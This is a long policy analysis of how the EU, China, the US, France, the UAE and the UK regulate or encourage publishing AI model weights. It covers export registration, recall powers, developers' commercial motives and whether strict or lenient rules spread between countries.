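These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026 and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

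### What can a recall achieve?

Since August 2026 the Act has also allowed the Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, the finished products that people use, but not for the models inside them. Withdrawal means stopping a product in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting a product back from the organisations that use it, or disabling it.

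Suppose the Commission decided that Mistral Large 4 was too dangerous. Mistral could comply with a withdrawal by deleting the model's page on Hugging Face and ending its own hosted access. A recall would be much harder, because Mistral could do little more than publish a warning and ask people to delete their copies.

The Commission's request would bind Mistral but not the people who had downloaded the model. National authorities have separate powers over AI systems that present a risk, and could order a European company to stop selling a product that contained Large 4. A recall could therefore remove the model from many commercial products in the EU but leave it on private machines and on servers outside the EU.

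The power would be most useful before the first upload, but it is less clear that the Commission could use it then. The Act imposes these duties on a "provider", which it defines as a company that develops a model and places it on the market, so a developer that had not yet released anything could argue that it was not a provider. Relying on that argument would be risky, because the Commission could act as soon as the model was released. Open weights make the Commission's own evaluation easier after release, since its experts can download the model instead of asking the company for access.

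### China's draft export catalogue

China's main rules for language models, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public inside the country, so a company that only published weights probably fell outside them. That changed on 16 October 2026, when China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology jointly published a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence (商务部, 2026). The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI.

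China requires a licence for a large model that meets any one of three conditions, according to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*: its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, it has at least two trillion parameters, or it ranks among the world's ten best. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also gives the two-trillion-parameter figure. A smaller model can still need a licence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, would have been covered through its ranking if DeepSeek had not already published it.

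The ranking condition is the vaguest of the three. It refers to assessments of performance, use or efficiency, but the draft does not identify which rankings count, as EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) notes, citing Reuters. It also depends on other companies' progress, so a model could need a licence in October and drop out of the top ten by December without any change to its weights.

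Other conditions depend on a model's training data. Under China's draft export controls, companies may not export a model that provides services after training on the country's "core data", and they need a licence if the training used "important data". Both terms are categories of sensitive data in Chinese law. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, from a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, explains that the model's size makes no difference in either case. An analyst quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the draft bans the export of "core large models" and restricts "important" ones, labels that refer to these data categories rather than to the models' ability.

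The draft also bans the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restricts technology that helps people find software vulnerabilities. A general-purpose model may be able to do both. It is unclear whether these entries would cover such a model or only specialised tools.

The ministry does not count hosted access as an export, so foreign customers can still use restricted models through an app, a website or an API. It treats installing a restricted model on machines abroad as an export, although a developer that uses its own overseas cloud can get a simplified licence. EconoTimes reports that researchers at major Chinese laboratories have asked for guidance on foreign-owned servers.

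China regulates the movement of the model itself but does not restrict hosted access. The United States did almost the reverse in June, when the Commerce Department restricted hosted access to Claude Fable 5 while published weights stayed exempt.

China may emphasize transfers partly because of Manus, an AI agent whose Chinese developer moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities blocked the sale in April 2026. 荣 argues that the affair helped push the government towards clearer rules on technology exports. The draft restricts publishing a model for everyone much less than selling technology to one foreign buyer.

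### Is uploading weights an export?

The draft excludes technology that is already public through open release or academic papers. This exclusion covers weights that a company has published, but it does not determine what the company must do before first uploading them.

The commerce ministry's answers to journalists, in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), suggest that uploading a model's weights for the first time counts as an export. They list the open release of AI technology among the exports that will qualify for automatic licences and other simplified treatment, so that companies can export "basically" as soon as they file. 财新网 likewise distinguishes models that are already open, which are exempt, from future releases, which can get an automatic licence.

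Automatic licensing would make an ordinary open release easy, but it would still give officials a record of upcoming releases. It probably would not help a developer whose model was on the banned list. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in discussions of the draft, told 玉渊谭天 that companies can apply for permission to export restricted technologies but cannot export banned ones.

Until a revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list and, if it is, register with the ministry in advance. This duty began on 16 October, before the 15 November close of the public consultation. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the duty also applies to exports already under way.

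Under the ministry's announcement, companies must register if they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under foreign control, and the ministry can add other situations by notice. An open-weight licence normally lets people in every country use the model, so publishing weights seems to count as licensing for use abroad. If so, a developer could not avoid registration by choosing ModelScope over Hugging Face, because foreigners would have the same permission either way. The announcement does not mention any platform.

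The registration form has questions about the recipient, the destination country, the intended use and the expected value of the export. These suit a sale to one company better than an open release, because a developer that gives weights to the whole world can't name the recipients or know what they will do with the model.

Companies have registered anyway. On 23 October, a week after the announcement, the Chinese developer MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had completed the registration required for the open release and overseas licensing of several models. 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026) reports that these included models MiniMax had not yet released. The notice is good evidence that developers treat open release as an export, but it also covers overseas licensing, so it doesn't prove that publication alone requires registration. According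 to 玉渊谭天, DeepSeek had also registered and gone ahead with its release by 22 October.

Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the registration rule was in force. At 2.8 trillion parameters, the model is well above the threshold, so Moonshot was required to register it. *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's main newspaper, 人民日报, later described the model as the world's largest open-source model but did not mention registration. Moonshot released the weights on the date it had promised, so registration, if it happened, did not delay the release.

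### Stricter proposals in China

The October draft is milder than some ideas officials had discussed. In the talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai before Kimi K3's release, officials considered limiting foreigners' access even to unreleased models, according to Reuters reporting cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Cheung and Wang add that officials raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. The draft instead leaves hosted access free and promises automatic licences for open release.

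Chinese legal scholars have proposed stricter rules for the most capable models. In May 2026, at a roundtable that the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court organised, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers:

| Technology | Rule for open release under Chen's proposal |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | File information with the regulator |
| Strategic and frontier | Pass a security assessment and comply with export controls |
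| Core technology affecting national security | No open release in principle, or only a limited one under strict control |

The catalogue also sorts exports into tiers, banning some, restricting others and leaving the rest free. But if a developer wanted to publish a frontier model that would face a security assessment under Chen's scheme, the draft would grant an automatic licence. For open release, the draft therefore treats Chen's middle tier much like the lowest one.

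Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban the release of models with certain dangerous abilities. Cheung and Wang describe a proposed list that includes models whose weights could help someone make parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or find weaknesses in computer systems. No such rule applied in November, but a strict version of Huang's would probably have kept Kimi K3.1 Pro closed, because it can exploit real software flaws.

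Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could plausibly lead the government to change course. He is less convinced by the common prediction that officials will ban open models to stop dissidents from using them. People in China have to pass identity checks to use the platforms that reach large audiences, so the government can trace them whether or not they wrote their messages with AI.

If the government changed course, the registration system would make a ban easier to carry out, because officials would know which large models were due for release and could contact the developers before the first upload. They could do this informally today, but a company that has to register is less likely to publish before they notice.

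### Which rule is the most lenient?

The United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom do not appear to have a law that requires developers to register a model, test it or get approval before publishing its weights. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. The UAE government has considerable influence over IFM, the country's main publisher of weights, because IFM is part of a state university.

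US federal law does not require any such step either, but California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a new model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. They do not need the state's approval to release the model under this law.

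The table compares the rules for a frontier model.

| Where | Who has duties | What they must do before release | Can the government stop the first upload? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Any company supplying the EU market with a model above 10²⁵ operations | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks and prepare documentation | Unclear; it can order withdrawal afterwards |
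| China | Companies exporting a model covered by the draft catalogue | Register with the Ministry of Commerce | Yes, by law or informal pressure |
| United States | Large developers covered by California's law | Publish a safety framework and a risk summary; no federal duty | Not under current federal rules, though officials could try |
| United Arab Emirates | No one specifically | Nothing specific | Probably, through its influence over IFM |
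| United Kingdom | No one specifically | Nothing specific; testing is voluntary | No specific power |

The UAE and the UK now have the most lenient rules on paper for releasing a frontier model, but neither yet has a developer that publishes the weights of a model close to the frontier. The UK's best-known laboratory, Google DeepMind, keeps its strongest models closed.

Of the two countries whose companies publish near-frontier weights, the United States is now slightly more lenient than China. A large American developer has to publish information about its model but doesn't need to register it with the government or get a licence. A Chinese developer has to register its model before release. The difference is small in practice as long as China lets companies publish within days, but it would matter much more if officials began refusing registrations.

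## Why do China, France, the United Arab Emirates and the United States favour open release?

All four governments hope open models will make them less dependent on foreign technology, and China and the United States also want other countries to build on theirs. The companies that publish the models have mostly commercial reasons. Publishing a model can win customers a developer couldn't otherwise reach or serve, and it increases demand for chips and cloud services, which some of these companies sell. A government is unlikely to forbid releases it thinks it benefits from, but a company may choose to stop publishing once it gains more from keeping its models closed.

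### China: few chips and little trust abroad

Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much as the United States and was two years behind as a result. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while China's main cloud companies spent less than $40 billion. Luong also cites an estimate of $98 billion for Chinese spending.

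A developer that is short of chips has two reasons to publish a model's weights. Other companies can run the model for customers the developer can't serve, as with Moonshot's Kimi K3. Outside developers can also improve the model or build on it at their own expense. DeepSeek and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, avoided the most expensive stage of training by starting from Alibaba's Qwen models. DeepSeek trained one further to make one of its smaller R1 models, and ByteDance turned another into a tool for captioning videos.

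Publishing models also helps Chinese companies reach foreign customers who don't want to send them data. Li Zixuan, Z.ai's product director, said in 2025 that Z.ai had to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API", meaning hosted access. Customers who run the model on their own machines don't have to share their data with the company, though they still have to trust that the model is sound.

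DeepSeek's success in January 2025 made these arguments more persuasive to other Chinese companies. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's most prominent defenders of closed models, but Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models that June. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes competitive pressure to release openly and notes that Alibaba and DeepSeek moved to more permissive licences between 2024 and 2025.

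Rough figures suggest that the strategy has won users. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face and American developers for 15.8%, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. In September 2025, 63% of the platform's new derivative models, which are made by altering an existing model, were based on Chinese models. Luong counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen by the end of that year, more than for any Western family of models.

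Nobody can measure how much people use these models, because no central record covers use on private machines. The number of models is also a poor guide to influence. Luong cites data from the research group Epoch AI showing that American developers had published 622 open models by 2025, while Chinese developers had published 337, up from 32 in 2022.

### What the Chinese government gains

The Chinese government supported open technology before any of these companies had a language model to publish. Webster points out that its 2017 AI plan encouraged "open source and openness", and the cities of Beijing and Hangzhou have since put millions into open-source AI. But DeepSeek appears to have succeeded with little or no direct state support. Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a government symposium only after the company's V3 model had attracted wide attention. The state probably did more to create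 good conditions for open release, by educating engineers and funding research, than to bring about any particular release.

Cheung and Wang identify a security motive. A Chinese ministry, bank or military unit that has a model's weights can run it offline and train it on classified data, and no foreign supplier can cut off access. By March 2025 at least 72 local government agencies had adopted versions of DeepSeek's models. Published weights also help Chinese chipmakers, who can tune their hardware and software to a popular model. Liang said it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, so the chipmakers need this help.

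Neither benefit strictly requires publication, since DeepSeek could give its weights privately to the army or to Huawei. Publication is more convenient because dozens of agencies and chipmakers don't have to negotiate with each developer. But these motives better explain why the government wants strong Chinese models than why it lets foreigners download them.

A desire for influence abroad helps explain why China favours open release. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping offered to help other countries develop AI, promote Chinese open-source models and train thousands of people in the developing world, according to *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026). The government says it aims to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, is more explicit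 about what China might gain, and expects countries that adopt free Chinese models to accept the technical standards and norms that come with them.

That is one scholar's expectation, and it may be too optimistic. Chinese developers do train some political restrictions into the weights, but a country that downloads Qwen can retrain it and has no obligation to China. Services may create more dependence than downloadable weights. Huawei, for example, has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa, where a customer would depend on a Chinese company even though the weights are free.

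### Doubts inside China

Chinese companies disagree on open release. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Chinese media described a dispute at Alibaba in January 2026 in which the technical team wanted to publish all the weights, while managers cared more about revenue from hosted access. Cheung and Wang think the dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business.

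The government has doubts too. A Chinese regulation on AI services calls for "equal emphasis on development and security", and Webster thinks officials have not yet decided how to balance the two for open weights. At a court roundtable in May 2026, the Peking University researcher Gu Lingyun worried that once people modify published weights and pass them on, neither the developer nor the regulator can track them. The Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interpreted the export controls the government proposed in October as a warning that it could stop releases if it wanted to.

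A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing China's largest models poses little danger to the country. Few people have enough computing power to use them against China, the engineer said, and the United States, which does, already has stronger ones. Z.ai benefits from open release, but the argument is reasonable as long as Chinese models are behind American ones. If a Chinese developer took the lead, publishing its model would give the United States a stronger model than its own.

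### France: independence from American suppliers

France's main developer, Mistral, was close to the government from the start. Cédric O, a former digital minister, was an early adviser and shareholder, and the state investment bank Bpifrance invested in its first funding round in June 2023.

That November, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. The three governments proposed codes of conduct, at first without penalties, and wanted the law to focus on products built with the models. They said they feared that strict rules would hold back European companies that were already behind American ones. Mistral had lobbied for a similar approach. After negotiators reached a deal in December, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce or invent. The final Act kept binding duties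 but made them lighter for open models without systemic risk.

Eleven weeks after the deal, Mistral launched its strongest model, Mistral Large, without releasing its weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled, because supporters of lighter rules had presented Mistral as an independent European company that published its models. Mistral may have sincerely wanted to protect open release, but it also wanted fewer duties for models it planned to keep closed.

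Mistral's strongest model, Large 4, is open again, with one important condition. Its licence, published in October 2026, lets people use, change and share the model, including for profit. But a company that sells access to hosted models needs a separate licence for any commercial use, however small its revenue, according to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) notes that the previous model came under Apache 2.0, a standard licence without that condition. A hospital can therefore run Large 4 internally under the published licence, but a cloud company needs a separate one to compete with Mistral using the model. Large 4 probably also fails the EU's test for a free and open-source model.

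In its release announcement, Mistral presents Large 4 as a way for organisations to own and control their AI, and stresses that it trained the model on European infrastructure. This fits the French government's aim of depending less on American suppliers, though Large 4 only partly achieves it. A French ministry could run the model without permission from an American AI company, but it would still need American hardware, because the standard version needs eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. Mistral also trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia chips, and the weights are on Hugging Face, an American platform.

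The ministry would also have to accept a much weaker model. At its release, Large 4 scored 26 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A model well below the frontier can still be useful to customers who mainly want control. With that control, they also become responsible for installing updates, such as the stronger safeguards Mistral plans after finding that the preview version could help people attack computer systems.

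### The United Arab Emirates: attention for a small country

The main developers in the United Arab Emirates are state institutions, so their motives are hard to separate from the government's. The Technology Innovation Institute, part of a government research council in Abu Dhabi, makes the Falcon models. The K2 models come from IFM, part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which the government founded in 2019.

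The UAE government wants an economy that relies less on oil, and it presents open models as a way to spread the benefits of AI beyond a few large companies. In 2024 the research council promised $300 million for a foundation to support open-source AI. Both institutes are also publicly funded, so they don't have to recover their costs by selling access.

Attention is probably another motive, although officials talk about it less. The UAE has about eleven million people, so its home market is small, and foreign researchers are more likely to try a new model from Abu Dhabi if they can download it. Falcon 40B briefly led Hugging Face's ranking of open models after its release in May 2023, which brought the institute far more publicity than an average hosted service would have.

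The licences have varied. The institute first asked companies to pay a 10% royalty on revenue above $1 million from Falcon 40B, but switched to Apache 2.0 within about a week. For the larger Falcon 180B, released that September, it required separate permission from anyone who wanted to offer hosted access. IFM has been more generous, publishing K2-V2 under Apache 2.0 in December 2025, along with the training data and code.

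Open release has made the UAE more visible, but the country still relies on foreign technology. The institute trained Falcon 180B on Amazon's cloud, and the advanced Nvidia chips that the UAE wants for its own data centres need American export licences. In September 2025 IFM and the Abu Dhabi company G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 further. The UAE could publish this better model partly because China had let Alibaba release Qwen2.5 openly.

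### The United States: competition with China

The Trump administration backed open weights in *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, six months after DeepSeek released R1. It argued that startups can use open models without depending on a closed developer, organisations can keep sensitive data in-house, and researchers can study the weights. The administration also expected open models to become global standards in some areas of business and research, and so to have "geostrategic value".

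The plan let developers decide whether to publish their models. The government would help mainly by making computing power easier for startups and academics to get, and by encouraging small businesses to adopt open models. This is weaker support than China's or the UAE's, and it shows that the government can favour open release without paying for the models.

By 2026 American officials had more reason to worry about Chinese competition. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warned that the frontier models the United States was betting on could be losing ground to cheaper open ones. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) estimated that without two new American models released that October, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Lambert also found that Western models win far more users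 than Chinese models of similar size and ability. American developers may therefore be able to regain users without fully catching up.

The US government has mostly avoided a general ban on Chinese models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mixture of limits on government purchases, technical defences by companies against distillation, and efforts to strengthen American open models. The efforts to strengthen American models give the government a reason not to restrict its own developers.

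### The industry letter of July 2026

Companies made the fullest American case for open release in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter that Nvidia organised while the government was considering restrictions. The 25 original signatories included Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The French company Mistral also signed.

The signatories argue that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. They expect costs to fall as developers compete, and customers to avoid getting locked into one supplier. They ask the government to fund shared data and testing tools, give startups more access to computing, and avoid "premature restrictions" that could drive innovation overseas.

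They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control after release and altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. They respond that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, that outsiders can help fix open models as they do open-source software, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

The argument about defenders is strong for cybersecurity. A company under attack by hackers may need a capable model it can run without asking permission, as Hugging Face did that same month. But the signatories don't discuss biological weapons, where giving defenders the same model may help much less. Software companies can repair a flaw within days, whereas a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute.

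Their comparison with open-source software also has limits, because researchers can't find a model's flaws by reading its weights the way programmers can find a faulty line by reading source code.

Many of the signatories also profit when other companies publish models. People who get a model free still pay for computing power to run it, so open release increases demand for Nvidia's chips, Dell's servers and Microsoft's cloud. Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator back young companies that would otherwise pay closed developers. These interests help explain why the companies signed before OpenAI and Google, which earn money from closed models, but don't make the signatories' arguments wrong.

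### Which motives weaken near the frontier?

Some motives give a developer reason to publish its best model, while for others a fairly good one is enough. The table gives a rough judgement of how each motive changes as a developer approaches the frontier.

| Motive | What happens near the frontier |
|---|---|
| Getting noticed | Weakens, because a leading model attracts attention even if it is closed |
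| Too few chips to serve customers | Remains until the developer can get more chips |
| Foreign distrust of hosted access | Remains, because a better model doesn't make the company more trusted |
| Independence from foreign suppliers | Remains, but the government could get the weights privately |
| Influence in developing countries | Weakens, because an older model is good enough for many uses |
| Selling chips and cloud services | Remains, because better models increase demand for both |

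The reasons against publishing also grow when a model has no free equal. Customers will pay more for hosted access to it, so the developer loses more revenue by publishing. Publishing also adds more risk, because people can't already download something as capable.

Meta is a good test because it has changed its policy twice. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that publishing the Llama models didn't undercut Meta's revenue because the company did not sell access to them. By late 2025 there were reports, cited by Luong, that Meta might keep its next flagship closed. It kept the first Muse Spark models closed in 2026, by which time it was offering developers hosted access through its own service. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that in September Meta would not say whether it would publish Muse Spark 1.3.

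In October Meta launched Muse Wonder as a closed model and, within a few days, published the weights of the weaker Muse Spark Open. Lambert ranks Muse Wonder behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and about level with the best models from OpenAI and Google. He thinks Muse Spark Open was probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, although Meta had already released version 1.3. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta explained that it wanted everyone to have access to "the best models", but it kept its own best model closed.

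Meta may have kept Muse Wonder closed for safety reasons, but safety can't explain the licence for Muse Spark Open, which requires a separate agreement for any company that uses the model in its products and earns more than $20 million a month. Moonshot, Mistral and the makers of Falcon 180B have also reserved some commercial rights, especially over hosted access. Developers in all four countries have therefore wanted the users that open release brings, while trying to keep other large companies from earning all the money.

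Alibaba also moved away from open release. In early August 2026 it promised to publish the weights of its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, within about a week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). A few days later, TechNode reported a plan to take a share of large users' revenue (*Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model*, 2026). On 16 November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Alibaba said the new model beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding tests (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*).

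China's draft export rules probably didn't force Alibaba to keep Qwen4-Max closed, because Moonshot had published a larger model twelve days earlier. Alibaba runs China's leading cloud service, so it can serve customers itself and has more to lose by giving the weights away. It had also kept an earlier flagship, Qwen3-Max, closed, so Qwen4-Max doesn't prove that the company has permanently changed course.

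DeepSeek's rules for open release depend on how close a model is to the frontier. On 3 December the company announced that it would approve hosted access and open release separately, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). It will rate each new model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model that is weaker than the best open-weight model in an area can follow the normal release procedure. If it matches or beats that model, DeepSeek must reduce the risks, test the weights without the filters of its hosted service, and get approval from an ethics committee. If the new model also matches the leading closed models, DeepSeek will publish it only after showing that it stays safely below critical danger levels.

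DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and it hasn't promised to publish its full analysis for the most capable models. It also compares its models with open alternatives, so a model's tier can change when another developer releases one. Suppose DeepSeek holds back a model because it is better at hacking than every open alternative. If Moonshot then releases a model that is even better at hacking, DeepSeek's model drops into the lowest tier for that area and faces fewer checks. A less cautious company can therefore make a cautious company's policy more permissive, even if no government changes its law.

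Moonshot is the main exception to the pattern. It published Kimi K3.1 Pro even though the model beat Anthropic's best closed model on one software engineering test. Moonshot still had both motives for publishing, because it is short of chips, partly because of American export controls, and faces the same distrust abroad as Z.ai. If the United States relaxed the controls, Moonshot could probably build stronger models, but it could also serve more customers itself and would have less reason to publish the weights.

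## Do strict rules in a large market spread abroad, or does release move to lenient countries?

Strict rules in a large market often spread abroad, because a company that sells there may find it cheaper to make one compliant product for the whole world. The rules have much less effect on a developer that gives its weights away and earns little in that market. Several strong developers already work in countries that allow open release, so they don't need to move to publish. Leniency can still spread, because each release makes the next one easier to justify.

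### The Brussels effect

In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argued that the EU exports its rules without treaties or other governments' cooperation. A company that wants European customers has to follow European law, and it often applies the same standards everywhere to avoid the cost of running two versions of a product. This is the de facto Brussels effect. In the de jure effect, other governments copy the EU's rules, sometimes because local companies that already follow them ask for it.

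In *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Bradford gives five conditions, all of which must hold:

1. **Market size.** The market has so many wealthy consumers that few global companies can afford to leave it.
2. **Regulatory capacity.** The government has the expertise and institutions to write detailed rules and enforce them.
3. **Strict standards.** The government is willing to set stricter rules than other countries do.
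4. **Targets that cannot easily move.** Consumers stay where they live, so a company must follow local rules to reach them. Investors' money can go elsewhere.
5. **Products too costly to vary by market.** The company gains more from one global standard than from using weaker rules where it can.

According to Bradford, the last condition explains most of the differences between industries. Sometimes the law prevents companies from acting differently in each country. Two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another, so the strictest competition authority can decide for every country. In other cases the obstacle is technology, cost or the company's reputation.

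### Applying the conditions to weights

The table compares hosted access with published weights, taking the EU as the strict market.

| Condition | Hosted access sold in the EU | Weights given away |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | Leaving means losing paying customers | Leaving costs only what publication earns indirectly |
| Regulatory capacity | The Commission can fine the developer and have the service changed | The Commission can fine the developer but can't change existing copies |
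| Strict standards | The developer must test the model and reduce serious risks | The same duties apply |
| Targets that cannot easily move | The customers are in Europe | The users are in Europe but can download from anywhere |
| Products too costly to vary | The developer can use different filters in each region | Everyone gets the same files, though the licence can vary |

Offering different weights in different countries is expensive if the versions diverge early in training. If a developer removed dangerous material from its training data to satisfy the EU, it would have to train a second model to offer an unfiltered version elsewhere. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) calls this "early forking" and expects its cost to encourage companies to offer the compliant version everywhere. Training only one version could save a developer a lot if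 the model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Chinese rules may already spread abroad in a similar way. China screens AI services for political content before the public can use them, and Chinese developers train some political restrictions into weights that people download worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung suggested that Chinese companies' exports might produce a "Beijing effect". The effect is weak for open-weight models because users can retrain them.

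But when a single set of files serves every country, a precaution the developer skips is missing in all of them. If a developer ignores the EU and publishes an untested model, Europeans can still download it. The Brussels effect depends on a government's power to keep non-compliant products away from its consumers, and the EU mostly lacks that power over model weights.

### A forecast from 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung wrote their forecast when the AI Act was still a proposal with no specific duties for general-purpose models. In their account, a company first decides whether to stay in the EU market and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant product elsewhere too. They expected many companies to do both for some "high-risk" products, such as medical devices and software for managing workers. They were less sure about foundation models, the large models on which other companies build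 products, and thought the effect there would depend partly on whether compliance required fundamental changes to the model.

They correctly foresaw that lawmakers might add duties for such models. Some companies have also adjusted their paperwork. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework explaining how its safety practices match both the EU's code of practice and California's law (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI still bases its decisions on its older Preparedness Framework, so the new document is stronger evidence that EU rules changed its disclosures than that they changed its models.

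California's law fits the forecast that copying by American states, notably California, was more plausible than copying by the federal government. However, Siegmann and Anderljung warn that it is hard to tell whether one government imitated another or both responded to the same problem.

They also thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because they didn't expect the United States to pass stricter legislation than the EU. Congress hasn't done so, but the Commerce Department's order in June 2026 had a similar effect for eighteen days. Anthropic couldn't vary its service by nationality, so the order's rule about foreigners' access to two closed models applied to everyone. The order would not have had this effect on published weights.

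### The race to the bottom

In a race to the bottom, governments weaken their rules because they fear losing companies to more lenient countries, even though each government might prefer strict rules everywhere.

France, Germany and Italy opposed binding AI duties in 2023 out of a similar fear, and the industry letter of July 2026 appealed to the same fear in the United States.

There is much less evidence of developers moving abroad to publish weights. A frontier developer would have to move its staff and secure chips in the new country, and its old government might object. When the developer of Manus moved from China to Singapore, Chinese authorities still blocked its sale to Meta. If a country bans release, it is more likely that a developer already working elsewhere will publish weights instead, as in the three-country example.

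### How one release helps justify the next

Leniency can also spread when people judge a new model by how much risk it adds to that from existing models. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises the risk of a serious attack by at most 5% above the level existing models have created. Ten releases that each add 5% would all pass, but together they would raise the risk by about 63%, since 1.05¹⁰ is about 1.63. If the regulator instead compared every model with the original level, the second release would fail.

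Once a model's weights are published, this comparison can loosen but not tighten again. A company can repair a hosted model, which allows a stricter comparison for the next one, but a published model stays available. Later developers in any country can keep pointing to it, whatever the law was where it was first released.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warned that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected its competitors to do so. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) describe how standards could fall quickly, if one careless company prompts the others to relax theirs, or gradually, if many small increases in risk add up unnoticed.

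The reasoning behind the ratchet is partly sound, because withholding a model may prevent little harm if people can already download an equivalent one. But Williams and colleagues point out that releasing another model leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the existing one, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Even then, accidents become more common as more people use risky models.

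The choice of comparison makes a large difference to how much testing a release needs. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, compares open-weight models with the best closed ones. A release that exceeds the closed frontier requires the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below it needs only lighter checks. An open-weight model could therefore qualify for lighter checks simply because closed models had improved. To limit such drift, developers should, under the framework, periodically review whether the overall trend in capability warrants a different threshold.

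In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons concerns whether a model could replace scarce experts whom a team would otherwise need, for example in a world with only the best models of 2023. Because the date is fixed, later releases by other companies don't change the comparison.

The ratchet could even weaken a strict country's rules without a change in the law. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice seems to let a developer consider open-weight models when deciding how well to secure its own models. It is less clear whether the developer can also consider them when deciding on safety measures. If so, a release in China could reduce what a European developer has to do.

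### Do companies' policies let them relax?

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six considered risk relative to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly.

| Developer | How another company's model could matter in 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
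| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
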